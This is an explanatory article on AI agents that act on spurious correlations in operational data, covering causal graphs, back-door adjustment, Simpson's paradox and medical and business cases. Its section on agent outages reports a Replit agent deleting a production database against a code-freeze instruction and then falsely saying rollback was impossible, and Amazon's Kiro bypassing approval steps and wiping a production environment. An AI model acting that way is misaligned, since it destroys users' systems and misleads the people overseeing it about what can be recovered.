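# AI agents that act on spurious correlations in operational data

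## What does it mean for an agent to act on a spurious correlation?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in an environment. It may be a program trained for one job, such as routing deliveries or setting prices, or a language model with access to tools, such as a server's command line. Many agents choose their actions from patterns in past records, such as what experts did in similar situations, which actions came before good outcomes, or which signals rose together before a failure. A spurious correlation is an association between two things that does not come from one causing the other in the way the agent assumes. The association may be real and may predict well, but it is a bad guide to action if the action will not bring about the outcome that accompanied it in the records.

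An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, writes the policy as π(a | s_t), the probability that the agent picks action a at step t given s_t, which contains the current observation and the interaction history. The agent never observes the underlying state of its environment directly, so two failures that look alike to it can differ in a hidden condition that determines whether a given remedy works.

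Operational data are the records that a running system leaves behind. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, describes the main kinds: metrics, which are measurements over time; logs, which record individual operations and the state of the system; and traces, which follow one request through every component that handles it. Operational data also include tickets, past actions and their outcomes. Researchers call the people or system that chose those actions the behaviour policy. Its choices were rarely random. Engineers restart servers that seem faulty and call in senior colleagues for outages that worry them, so the records mix the effects of an action with the reasons for taking it.

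### Seeing and doing

Suppose an agent must estimate how likely a service is to recover if the agent restarts it. It can compute P(recovery | restart), the share of past restarts after which the service recovered, from the logs. But it needs P(recovery | do(restart)), the probability of recovery if the agent restarts the service whatever the circumstances. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and a random disturbance. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines the intervention do(x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged.

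A garden sprinkler, an old example of Pearl's, makes the difference visible. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use it with four variables: the season t, the sprinkler setting d, the rain r and the slipperiness of the pavement s. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, and these two determine how slippery the pavement is. Seeing the sprinkler at setting d and putting it there by hand lead to different distributions:

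Seeing: P(t, r, s | d) = P(t | d) P(r | t) P(s | d, r)

Doing: P(t, r, s | do(d)) = P(t) P(r | t) P(s | d, r)

The probability of rain when the sprinkler is found running and the probability of rain after someone turns it on differ only in how likely each season is taken to be. If the gardener waters mostly in the dry months, a running sprinkler is evidence of a dry month and so of little rain. Someone who turns it on learns nothing about the month by doing so. An agent that uses the ordinary conditional probability to forecast the effect of turning on the sprinkler therefore attributes the season's effect on rain to the sprinkler.

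Pearl argues that a probability distribution contains nothing about how it would change if outside conditions changed, so any causal conclusion from observational records rests on a causal assumption that those records cannot test. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies this point to language models, which learn mostly from text that others wrote, a passive record of which things occurred together. The paper favors world models, which predict the next state from the current state and an action, because they take the action as an explicit input. But it acknowledges that a world model trained only on passive data can also learn spurious correlations, so including the action as an input does not by itself make the model's predictions causal.

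### Four sources of misleading association

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes*, a cell biology paper, restates this principle and adds that selecting cases by a common effect of two variables can also make them dependent. An agent can therefore go wrong by reversing cause and effect, or by overlooking a common cause, a selection effect or a coincidence.

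A confounder causes both the action and the outcome, which makes them move together. The Coder Cafe's *lurking variables* describes engineers who see kernel panics, crashes of the operating system's core, increase just after a new kernel version starts rolling out. They roll the version back, but the panics continue. Machines on one hardware platform had a 1% chance of a panic within 24 hours, compared with 10% on another. If, for example, 80% of the machines on the new kernel were on the less reliable platform, compared with 20% of those on the old kernel, the new kernel would show a panic rate of 8.2% and the old one 2.8%, even if the kernel version had no effect.

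Reverse causation is simpler, but easy to miss in a dashboard. An autoscaler is a program that adds servers when a service slows down, so server counts and response times rise together. An agent that concludes the extra servers are causing the slowness will remove some, which will make the service even slower. Server count and response time affect each other in a loop. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that a causal diagram can represent such loops by treating the same variable at different times as different variables. For example, response time at 10:00 affects the server count at 10:05, which affects response time at 10:10.

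The way records are selected can create a spurious correlation before an agent reads any of them. A collider is a common effect of two things, and selecting cases by it makes its causes appear related. Suppose that traffic surges and faulty software releases each happen on one day in ten, independently, and that a team opens a ticket on any day with either. Out of 100 days, one has both, nine have only a surge, nine have only a faulty release, and 81 have no ticket. The tickets therefore show a faulty release on one of the ten surge days and on all nine days without a surge. An agent that plans releases from the tickets would conclude that surges protect against faults and would schedule its releases for the busiest days, even though the fault rate is actually 10% with or without a surge. Administrative databases have this structure more often than their users notice. In *Addressing Selection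 and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data*, the collider is presence in the database, which includes only patients with both dental and medical insurance.

A correlation can also arise by chance. Large systems record thousands of metrics, and if an agent compares 10,000 unrelated ones with a spike in errors and keeps any match close enough to occur by chance only 1% of the time, it will keep about 100. As a warning to its engineers, Google cites the number of computer science doctorates awarded in the United States between 2000 and 2009, which tracked cheese consumption per head with an r² of 0.94 (a straight-line fit to one series accounts for 94% of the variation in the other). An agent that restarts whichever component best matches the spike may be acting on a similar coincidence, though the component's name makes the link sound plausible. Fresh data will usually expose a coincidence,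 but an association produced by a confounder, reversed causation or a biased selection rule will appear again in next month's logs.

### Causal graphs and back-door adjustment

A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct causal influences as arrows. Its content lies mostly in the arrows left out. As Pearl points out, drawing an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown size, whereas leaving one out assumes there is no direct influence.

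An action and an outcome can be associated through any chain of arrows between them, whichever way the arrows point. A chain that runs forward from the action to the outcome carries the action's effect. Pearl calls a chain that begins with an arrow into the action a back-door path, and the association it carries is spurious. Holding a variable fixed, by comparing only cases in which it has the same value, blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider. A path through a collider is already blocked, and holding the collider fixed opens it. The ticket archive held a collider fixed, which opened a path between surges and releases.

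From these rules follows the back-door criterion. A set of variables S is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if no member of S is a descendant of X, meaning something that X influences directly or through other variables, and if S blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s)

In words: compute the outcome rate for the action separately within each group s, then average the rates, weighting each group by its share of all cases. Ordinary conditioning averages the same rates with different weights:

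P(y | x) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s | x)

Each group's weight here is its share of the cases that received action x. If operators reserve an action for hard cases, those cases dominate its average, and the action looks bad because the cases were hard.

### The failover log

The two averages can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a company's log holds 1,000 incidents, half minor and half severe. The operators usually left minor incidents alone and usually failed over in severe ones, meaning they moved the service from a failing machine or cluster to a standby.

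| Incidents | With failover | Recovered | Without failover | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

Failover did better by 5 percentage points in minor incidents and by 20 in severe ones. But anyone who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that failover lowers the chance of recovery by 19 points.

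The graph has three arrows: from severity to failover, because operators reacted to severity; from severity to recovery, because severe incidents are harder to fix; and from failover to recovery, the effect in question. One back-door path runs from failover back to severity and on to recovery. Severity blocks it, and failover does not influence severity, which the operators assessed before they acted. So severity satisfies the criterion, if the graph is right and nothing else drove both the choice and the result. Half of all incidents fall in each group, which gives

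P(recovery | do(failover)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

P(recovery | do(no failover)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

Failover raises the chance of recovery by 12.5 points. The raw figure of 59% used the same 95% and 50% recovery rates, but weighted them 0.2 and 0.8 because 400 of the 500 failovers took place in severe incidents. For incidents without failover, the weights were reversed, which gives a misleadingly high 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78%.

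An agent that learned from the bottom row never to fail over would recover 600 of the next 1,000 incidents, given the same mix. The operators recovered 685, and an agent that always failed over would recover 725. The agent that acted on the raw correlation would do worse than the operators whose records it learned from, even though it read those records accurately.

Adjusting for severity requires incidents both with and without failover at each severity level, a condition that Igelström and colleagues call positivity. If the operators had failed over in every severe incident, the log would contain no severe incidents without failover, and the 30% in the calculation would have no data behind it. The log must also contain the confounder. If nobody recorded severity, the agent has only the bottom row of the table. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) notes that the back-door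 criterion fails when a common cause of the action and the outcome is unobserved. Logs often omit such causes. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, mention the managerial judgment behind past prices and routes.

### The same numbers with another graph

Statisticians use the name Simpson's paradox for this reversal, in which an association changes sign once the cases are split into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* cites early Covid-19 data in which a larger share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China. Cases in Italy were older on average.

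An agent should not always trust the finer breakdown. Suppose the failover table has the same numbers, but its rows record whether the service's cache, its fast store of recently used data, was warm or cold ten minutes after the operators acted. Warm replaces minor and cold replaces severe. Suppose too that the operators tossed a coin to decide whether to fail over. Then 80% of failovers led to a cold cache, against 20% of the incidents left alone, and services with a cold cache recovered about half as often as those with a warm one (46% against 91%). The coin toss removes all back-door paths, so the bottom row gives the causal effect. Failover lowers the recovery rate by 19 points, mainly by leaving the cache cold. Splitting by cache state would hide this harm, because it compares failovers only with incidents left alone that ended with the cache in the same state.

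The same table therefore supports an effect of plus 12.5 points or minus 19, depending on which way an arrow in the graph points. Researchers call this an identification problem. An action's effect is identified if it could be computed from the available assumptions and an unlimited amount of the available kind of data. The table alone does not identify the effect of failover, even with a million more rows in the same proportions, but the table and a graph together do.

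*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why the reversal feels impossible. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every group and does not change the size of the groups, it must make the outcome more likely overall. This theorem is about actions, but people wrongly apply it to observed proportions. In the severity story, its conditions hold, so failover helps overall and the raw figures are misleading. In the cache story, failover changes the size of the groups, so the theorem does not apply.

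A timestamp would distinguish these two stories, because severity comes before the decision and the state of the cache comes after it. But time order is not a general test. In one of Pearl's graphs, two hidden causes both affect the third variable, and one also affects the action while the other affects the outcome. Adjusting for the third variable, which is a collider, creates a bias that was not there before, even though the variable may well precede the action and looks like a natural thing to adjust for. To decide whether to adjust, someone has to know, or defensibly assume, how the system produces its records.

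### When a correlation is enough

Many good decisions rest on forecasts alone, so agents don't always need a causal graph before acting on a correlation. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker in a drought, who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, with another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Both would benefit from a study of rain, but the first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only the probability of rain.

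They put the contrast in one equation. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. The change in payoff from a change in the decision is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision at a given level of the outcome, such as how much an umbrella helps in a given amount of rain. Evaluating it requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the decision to carry one requires only a prediction. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends on ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the dance on rain.

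Their example is joint replacement among older Americans. Hip or knee surgery causes months of pain and disability before patients benefit, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died in that window, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that group's operations to eligible patients of middling risk averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirected 158 million dollars, but it also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

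The model's coefficients did not need to be causal for any of this, but that is true only under narrow conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may cause some of them, in which case the decision would affect the outcome being predicted. They also took the medical benefit of surgery as known. Similarly, a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because nobody doubts that umbrellas keep people dry. Most pure prediction problems still involve a causal question, but the effect is zero or already known.

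Storage disks are an operational example. After one disk fails, a second is more likely to fail soon, partly because a single event, such as a power surge or an operator's mistake, can affect both (Brooker, 2016). An agent that responds to the first failure by copying the data elsewhere needs to know that the risk has risen and that copies preserve data, but not why the failures are linked. If it instead shuts the first disk down early to protect the second, it assumes that one disk's failure harms the other, and the shutdown does nothing against a power surge. Restarts, rollbacks and failovers nearly always depend on a causal assumption like this, because they are meant to change the outcome that the agent is forecasting.

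A forecast can also begin to affect the outcome it predicts once an agent acts on it. In the failover log, 91% of minor incidents recovered and 46% of severe ones, so severity is a good predictor of recovery. Suppose standby capacity is scarce and an agent uses this forecast to ration it, withholding failover from severe incidents because they are less likely to recover. Recovery among them drops from 46% to 30%. The new records then support the agent's low forecast for severe incidents even more strongly than the old ones did. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this pattern in medicine, where doctors use predicted outcomes to decide on treatment. Because deploying a model is itself an intervention, the paper urges hospitals to judge such models by what happens to treatment and to patients once the models are in use.

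## Has this happened in real operations?

Claude, Anthropic's language model, has repeatedly misdiagnosed outages of its own service. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie described how this happens. Palcuie works on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running and often asks the model for help before looking at a dashboard.

### A lost cache that looks like heavy demand

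A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. These vectors never change, so servers save them in a key-value cache. In a phase called prefill, a server fills the cache by processing the whole prompt in one pass, which takes a lot of computation. It then generates the reply, reusing the cached vectors for all earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt is 9,000 tokens long and the reply has reached 1,000. A server that still has the cache can continue by processing one token, but a server that has lost it must first process all 10,000 again.

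The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When it fails, the servers must suddenly prefill many prompts again, and Anthropic has no computing power set aside for this. On Palcuie's graphs, prefill requests roughly double when errors appear, and both later fall together. (The published transcript has "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".) Whenever Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, Claude answered that request volume had increased, that this was a capacity problem, and that the team should add servers.

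Claude's explanation differs from the true one only in its first link:

Claude's explanation: more demand → more prefill requests → overload → errors

What happened: lost cache → more prefill requests → overload → errors

The mistake is easy to miss because capacity really did run short. New servers might relieve the overload, but the cache would still be broken. Palcuie advises finding out what happened to the cache and salvaging it if possible. Counting the requests arriving from customers would help distinguish higher demand from a broken cache, because the count should rise with demand but stay level if only the cache has failed. Automatic retries of failed requests can blur the difference, however.

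Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the correction to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model, fixed this one case, but Claude kept confusing correlation with causation in what he called "the other 99 situations". This is probably because the note explains only one pair of lines on one graph. If restarts and errors rose together on another graph because a health check restarts any server that fails, Claude would need to know about the health check, which the note about the cache doesn't mention. According to Palcuie, new engineers also mistake the cache graph for a capacity problem. Experienced ones have seen the outage before and know to consider other explanations.

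Palcuie's account is good evidence that the error recurs, since it comes from an engineer who saw the error repeatedly and works for the company that makes the model. It does not show that an agent caused an outage. Claude proposed an action, but a human rejected the diagnosis, and Palcuie did not describe anyone adding servers on Claude's advice. Palcuie also did not say how often Claude was right about other incidents.

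### Two better diagnoses

The same talk described a case in which Claude outperformed its user. On New Year's Eve, internal server errors began rising on the model Claude Opus 4.5, and Palcuie asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to investigate. Claude Code had a guide he had written to the path a request takes through the system, and a second file explaining where the company keeps its data.

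Within seconds the agent traced the errors to an unhandled exception in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so the agent opened some of the failing requests and found that the bug appeared when a request contained 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending exactly 22 images, and all had started that night. The agent then searched for related accounts and found roughly 4,000, created at nine a minute with the same email template and provider. About 3,800 had not yet sent a request. The agent told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Otherwise, Palcuie would have reported a software bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse.

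Here too, several things had risen together. But the agent looked for what the failing requests had in common, using each result to choose its next query, until it found a common cause of the errors and the odd traffic. In the cache incidents, it had stopped at the first two lines that matched. Palcuie considers language models superhuman at gathering signals but much less reliable at working out what those signals mean. In an interview for QCon London (2026), he said that the model sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer can and "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior".

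*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu) describes an agent that an Amazon team uses to investigate alarms for Kiro, the company's AI coding product. One alarm looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated cells. A general shortage would have affected the other cells too. Its hypothesis was that quotas were uneven between cells, and checking this exposed a hidden bug in a system the service depended on.

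Somarouthu's team has an interest in the result because it runs the agent on the product it sells. The agent completes about 250 investigations a month. Its setup limits the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause, since 96.9% of its tool calls only read data and its unattended sessions have read-only access by default. The agent must also test and rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion, and Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. Neither company gives an error rate, which is easier to measure with benchmarks.

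### Medical scores that partly measured care

The best evidence of harm in real operations comes from prediction scores that people acted on. In three medical cases, the score partly reflected the care patients received, but its users took it as a measure of how ill the patients were or would become.

The earliest case was a near miss in the mid-1990s, when researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics. A model made of readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. Caruana (2017) explains that this pattern was real because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. Sending them home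 because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that kept the risk low.

The researchers noticed the rule before anyone used the models on patients. They worried that the neural networks might have learned things they couldn't see, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, even though it was less accurate. Verma and Gill give its AUC as 0.77 and the neural network's as 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

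A later, more transparent model showed the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, which the old rules had not revealed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says such a pattern is not necessarily right or wrong. It would be useful to an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, but not to a hospital deciding whom to admit. No one tested the explanation for the asthma pattern by withholding treatment from asthmatics, so it rests on medical knowledge and on how hospitals treated these patients.

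American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score that predicted health costs, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

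The score predicted a patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the health system used it as a guide to need. Sicker people cost more on average, but costs also depend on access to care. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poor transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A low score could therefore mean that a patient was healthy, or that they were ill and getting little care.

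The score looked fair as a forecast of costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

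The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the score, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%.

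The evidence about the cause is unusually strong because the researchers had the score's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' later health. They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The study did not measure how much missing the program harmed patients' health. That depends on how much the program would have helped them, and health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

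The third score was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The score rose when a patient's record showed signs of sepsis, but some of those signs were steps doctors take when they already suspect it, such as giving antibiotics.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the score on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The study measured the score's performance over the whole stay, then only before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally only before the first sign that doctors had begun to respond. Such a sign was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds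 up in the blood during severe illness.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had started to respond before the patient met the criteria. An alert after doctors have started to respond is often correct but adds little to what they know. Before they responded, the score did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation, which found that sepsis patients did not receive antibiotics any faster when a hospital used the score. They also warn that false alarms can tire staff and lead to unnecessary treatment, though their study did not measure such harm.

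Much of the decline could be due to timing, because the record contains less information when predictions are made earlier. To account for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second test and the third, while that of Epic's score fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop in Epic's score suggests some reliance on doctors' behavior. The study covered only one medical center. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic's spokesperson replied that organizations using other workflows had published evidence that the model helped patients.

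Epic released a new version in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognizing sepsis. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. So a model can include traces of doctors' decisions and still give useful early warning.

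The new result is still somewhat uncertain because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. If so, the alerts helped create cases that were then counted as correct predictions. The researchers considered a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version.

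### Advertising and customer retention

Two well-known business cases are based on experiments, which provide stronger evidence about causes than medical records can. In both, the companies' measurements, even if accurate, could have led them to spend money on the wrong people.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) studied advertisements that eBay bought on search engines. People who clicked on them often went on to buy something, so the advertisements seemed to pay for themselves many times over. But someone who already intends to shop on eBay is more likely both to click and to buy. This intention is a confounder that eBay's sales records do not contain.

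In 2012, eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, while continuing on Google. Free search results recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. For other search terms, eBay suspended its advertisements in randomly chosen regions covering about 30% of the country. An analysis of ordinary sales records had estimated the return on this spending at more than 1,600%, even after adjusting for region and time. The experiment found a return of minus 63%. The advertisements attracted new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

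Companies make a slightly different mistake in customer retention. They predict which customers are likely to leave and send offers to those at the highest risk, assuming that these customers are also the easiest to persuade to stay. Suppose an offer reduces one customer's chance of leaving from 80% to 79% and another's from 30% to 15%. A company that ranks customers by risk will choose the first, although the offer reduces the second customer's risk by 15 times as much.

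In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this assumption with field experiments at a mobile phone company and a membership organization. The companies assigned retention offers at random, so she could estimate the effect of an offer on different kinds of customer. The customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best targets, and choosing customers by how strongly they responded to the offer prevented more departures. As with eBay, people wasted money by following a measurement, and no autonomous agent was involved. An agent given the same figures and control of the budget could make the same mistake without anyone reviewing each decision.

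### Agent outages in 2025 and 2026

Agents have damaged production systems, but in the best-known cases the public evidence points to disobeyed instructions or excessive permissions. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online programming service, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything during a code freeze. Afterwards the agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data, within a couple of hours according to The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent*. The agent's disobedience and false advice explain the harm without any misread correlation.

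Later that year, Amazon's Kiro caused a 13-hour outage in China of Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Stack reports that the agent bypassed approval steps, wiped a production environment and decided to recreate it. Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access controls, saying that an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. This explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. It may have wrongly concluded that the environment was causing a fault, or it may have had some other reason.

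Outages caused by AI-written code are more common, but they result from programming errors rather than from an agent misreading a running system and acting on that misreading. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had an outage caused by AI-written code.

The closest match is a failure that Sayali Patil, who worked on infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, says she watched happen. She describes it in VentureBeat's *AI agents are quietly generating chaos engineering failures enterprises don't track yet*. An agent detected that a service was responding slowly and restarted its servers. It had no information that three other services were handling peak traffic, that 87% of a shared pool of connections was in use, or that a database was rebuilding an index. Requests surged back to the service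 as it restarted, and the slowdown became a much wider failure.

If restarts had usually fixed slow responses in the past, the agent was relying on an association that held only when the rest of the system had spare capacity. Patil does not give the company, date or duration, or say what caused the original slowdown. The case may combine several incidents, since she presents it as a "failure mode". Her account is plausible first-hand testimony, but nobody outside the company can check it.

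Other reports of agent outages are about ordinary automation. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), written by a Cisco executive, opens with an imagined incident in which three agents bring down a database. It then says this kind of failure is already happening and cites 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare. All three involved bad interactions between conventional programs, which followed fixed rules and did not infer causes from correlations. At Amazon, for example, a delayed process replaced a newer configuration with an older one just as a cleanup process was deleting the older one.

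In August 2026, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein still described a serious outage of this kind as something to come. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that some companies will let agents respond first when a system fails, and that this will work in many cases. He worries about a complex incident in which the agents' attempted repairs make things worse before any human gets involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the repairs at once, perhaps while the agents were still trying new ones.

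### What public incident reports leave out

An incident report can show that an agent acted on a spurious correlation only if it includes what the agent observed, what it concluded and what was actually wrong. Public accounts usually cover the action and the damage. They may also mention the permissions that allowed the action, as Amazon's did, since a company can check and change permissions more easily than it can reconstruct a model's reasoning.

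Incident reports may not mention the agent. Patil argues that most organizations have no category for an incident that begins with an agent's action, so they file it as a service restart or a shortage of connections. She cites a 21% rise in reported AI incidents between 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers AI incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how often agents misread the systems they were operating.

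Companies also use language models to write reports on outages. Palcuie finds Claude good at assembling timelines but poor at identifying root causes, because it settles on a single explanation and lacks the system's history. The drafts are readable and convincing, and he has seen the truth get lost when unchecked drafts spread through a company. His team now tells Claude to mark uncertain points for a human to resolve. Without such checks, the official report on an outage could repeat an agent's mistake of treating a correlation as the cause.

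Hypothetical incidents can be mistaken for real ones. VentureBeat's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently — and wrongly*, also by Patil, opens with an agent that mistakes a scheduled batch job for a fault and rolls back a healthy system, causing a four-hour outage. Patil calls this a "scenario" and doesn't name a company where it happened, but a SwissFinanceAI article with the same title retold it as "a recent incident". Evidence of real incidents can also disappear. Shortly after the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across a user's account of Google's Gemini CLI agent deleting files, but the user has since removed the post.

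Harmless mistakes are the least likely to become public. If an agent restarts a server for the wrong reason and the service recovers anyway, the log records a successful repair and nobody has a reason to investigate. Researchers were able to find the errors in the medical scores because hospitals had kept separate records of the score, the treatment and the patient's later condition, even for patients whose care had raised no alarm. A company could check an operations agent in a similar way by recording each diagnosis before anyone acts on it and comparing it with the cause that engineers eventually find.

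## Why does copying expert behaviour teach the wrong cause?

The simplest way to build an agent from operational data is to train it to do what the experts did. This method, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The log supplies pairs (x, a), where x is the recorded situation and a is the action the expert took in it. Training looks for the policy π that best predicts the actions:

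π̂ = arg min_π E[ℓ(π(x), a)]

The function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the expert's action, and E averages it over the log. Engineers then test the policy on records kept out of training. Neither measure depends on why the expert acted, so a policy can do well on both through what researchers call causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanies the right action without causing it.

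The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

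Suppose the driver brakes ten times in an hour and the policy makes ten decisions a second. If the policy brakes whenever the light is on, it will be wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 20 of 36,000 decisions. It will do equally well on held-out recordings, because the light followed the pedal in those too. But ten of the 20 errors occur when the driver saw a reason to brake. When the policy drives, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

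In do-notation, P(brake | light on) is close to 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking, because switching the light on by hand gives the driver no reason to brake. Operational logs contain similar signals. If engineers always put a service into maintenance mode just before restarting it, an agent trained to copy them can predict nearly every restart from the maintenance flag. If nobody sets the flag once the agent is in charge, the agent will not restart a failing service.

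### When more input makes a policy worse

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned each task by trial and error. Each task had two versions with the same networks and demonstrations, except that in one version the cloned policy also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a small symbol on the game screen.

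All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, adding the symbol showing the previous action lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play, so choosing between the two policies by held-out error would have selected the worse player.

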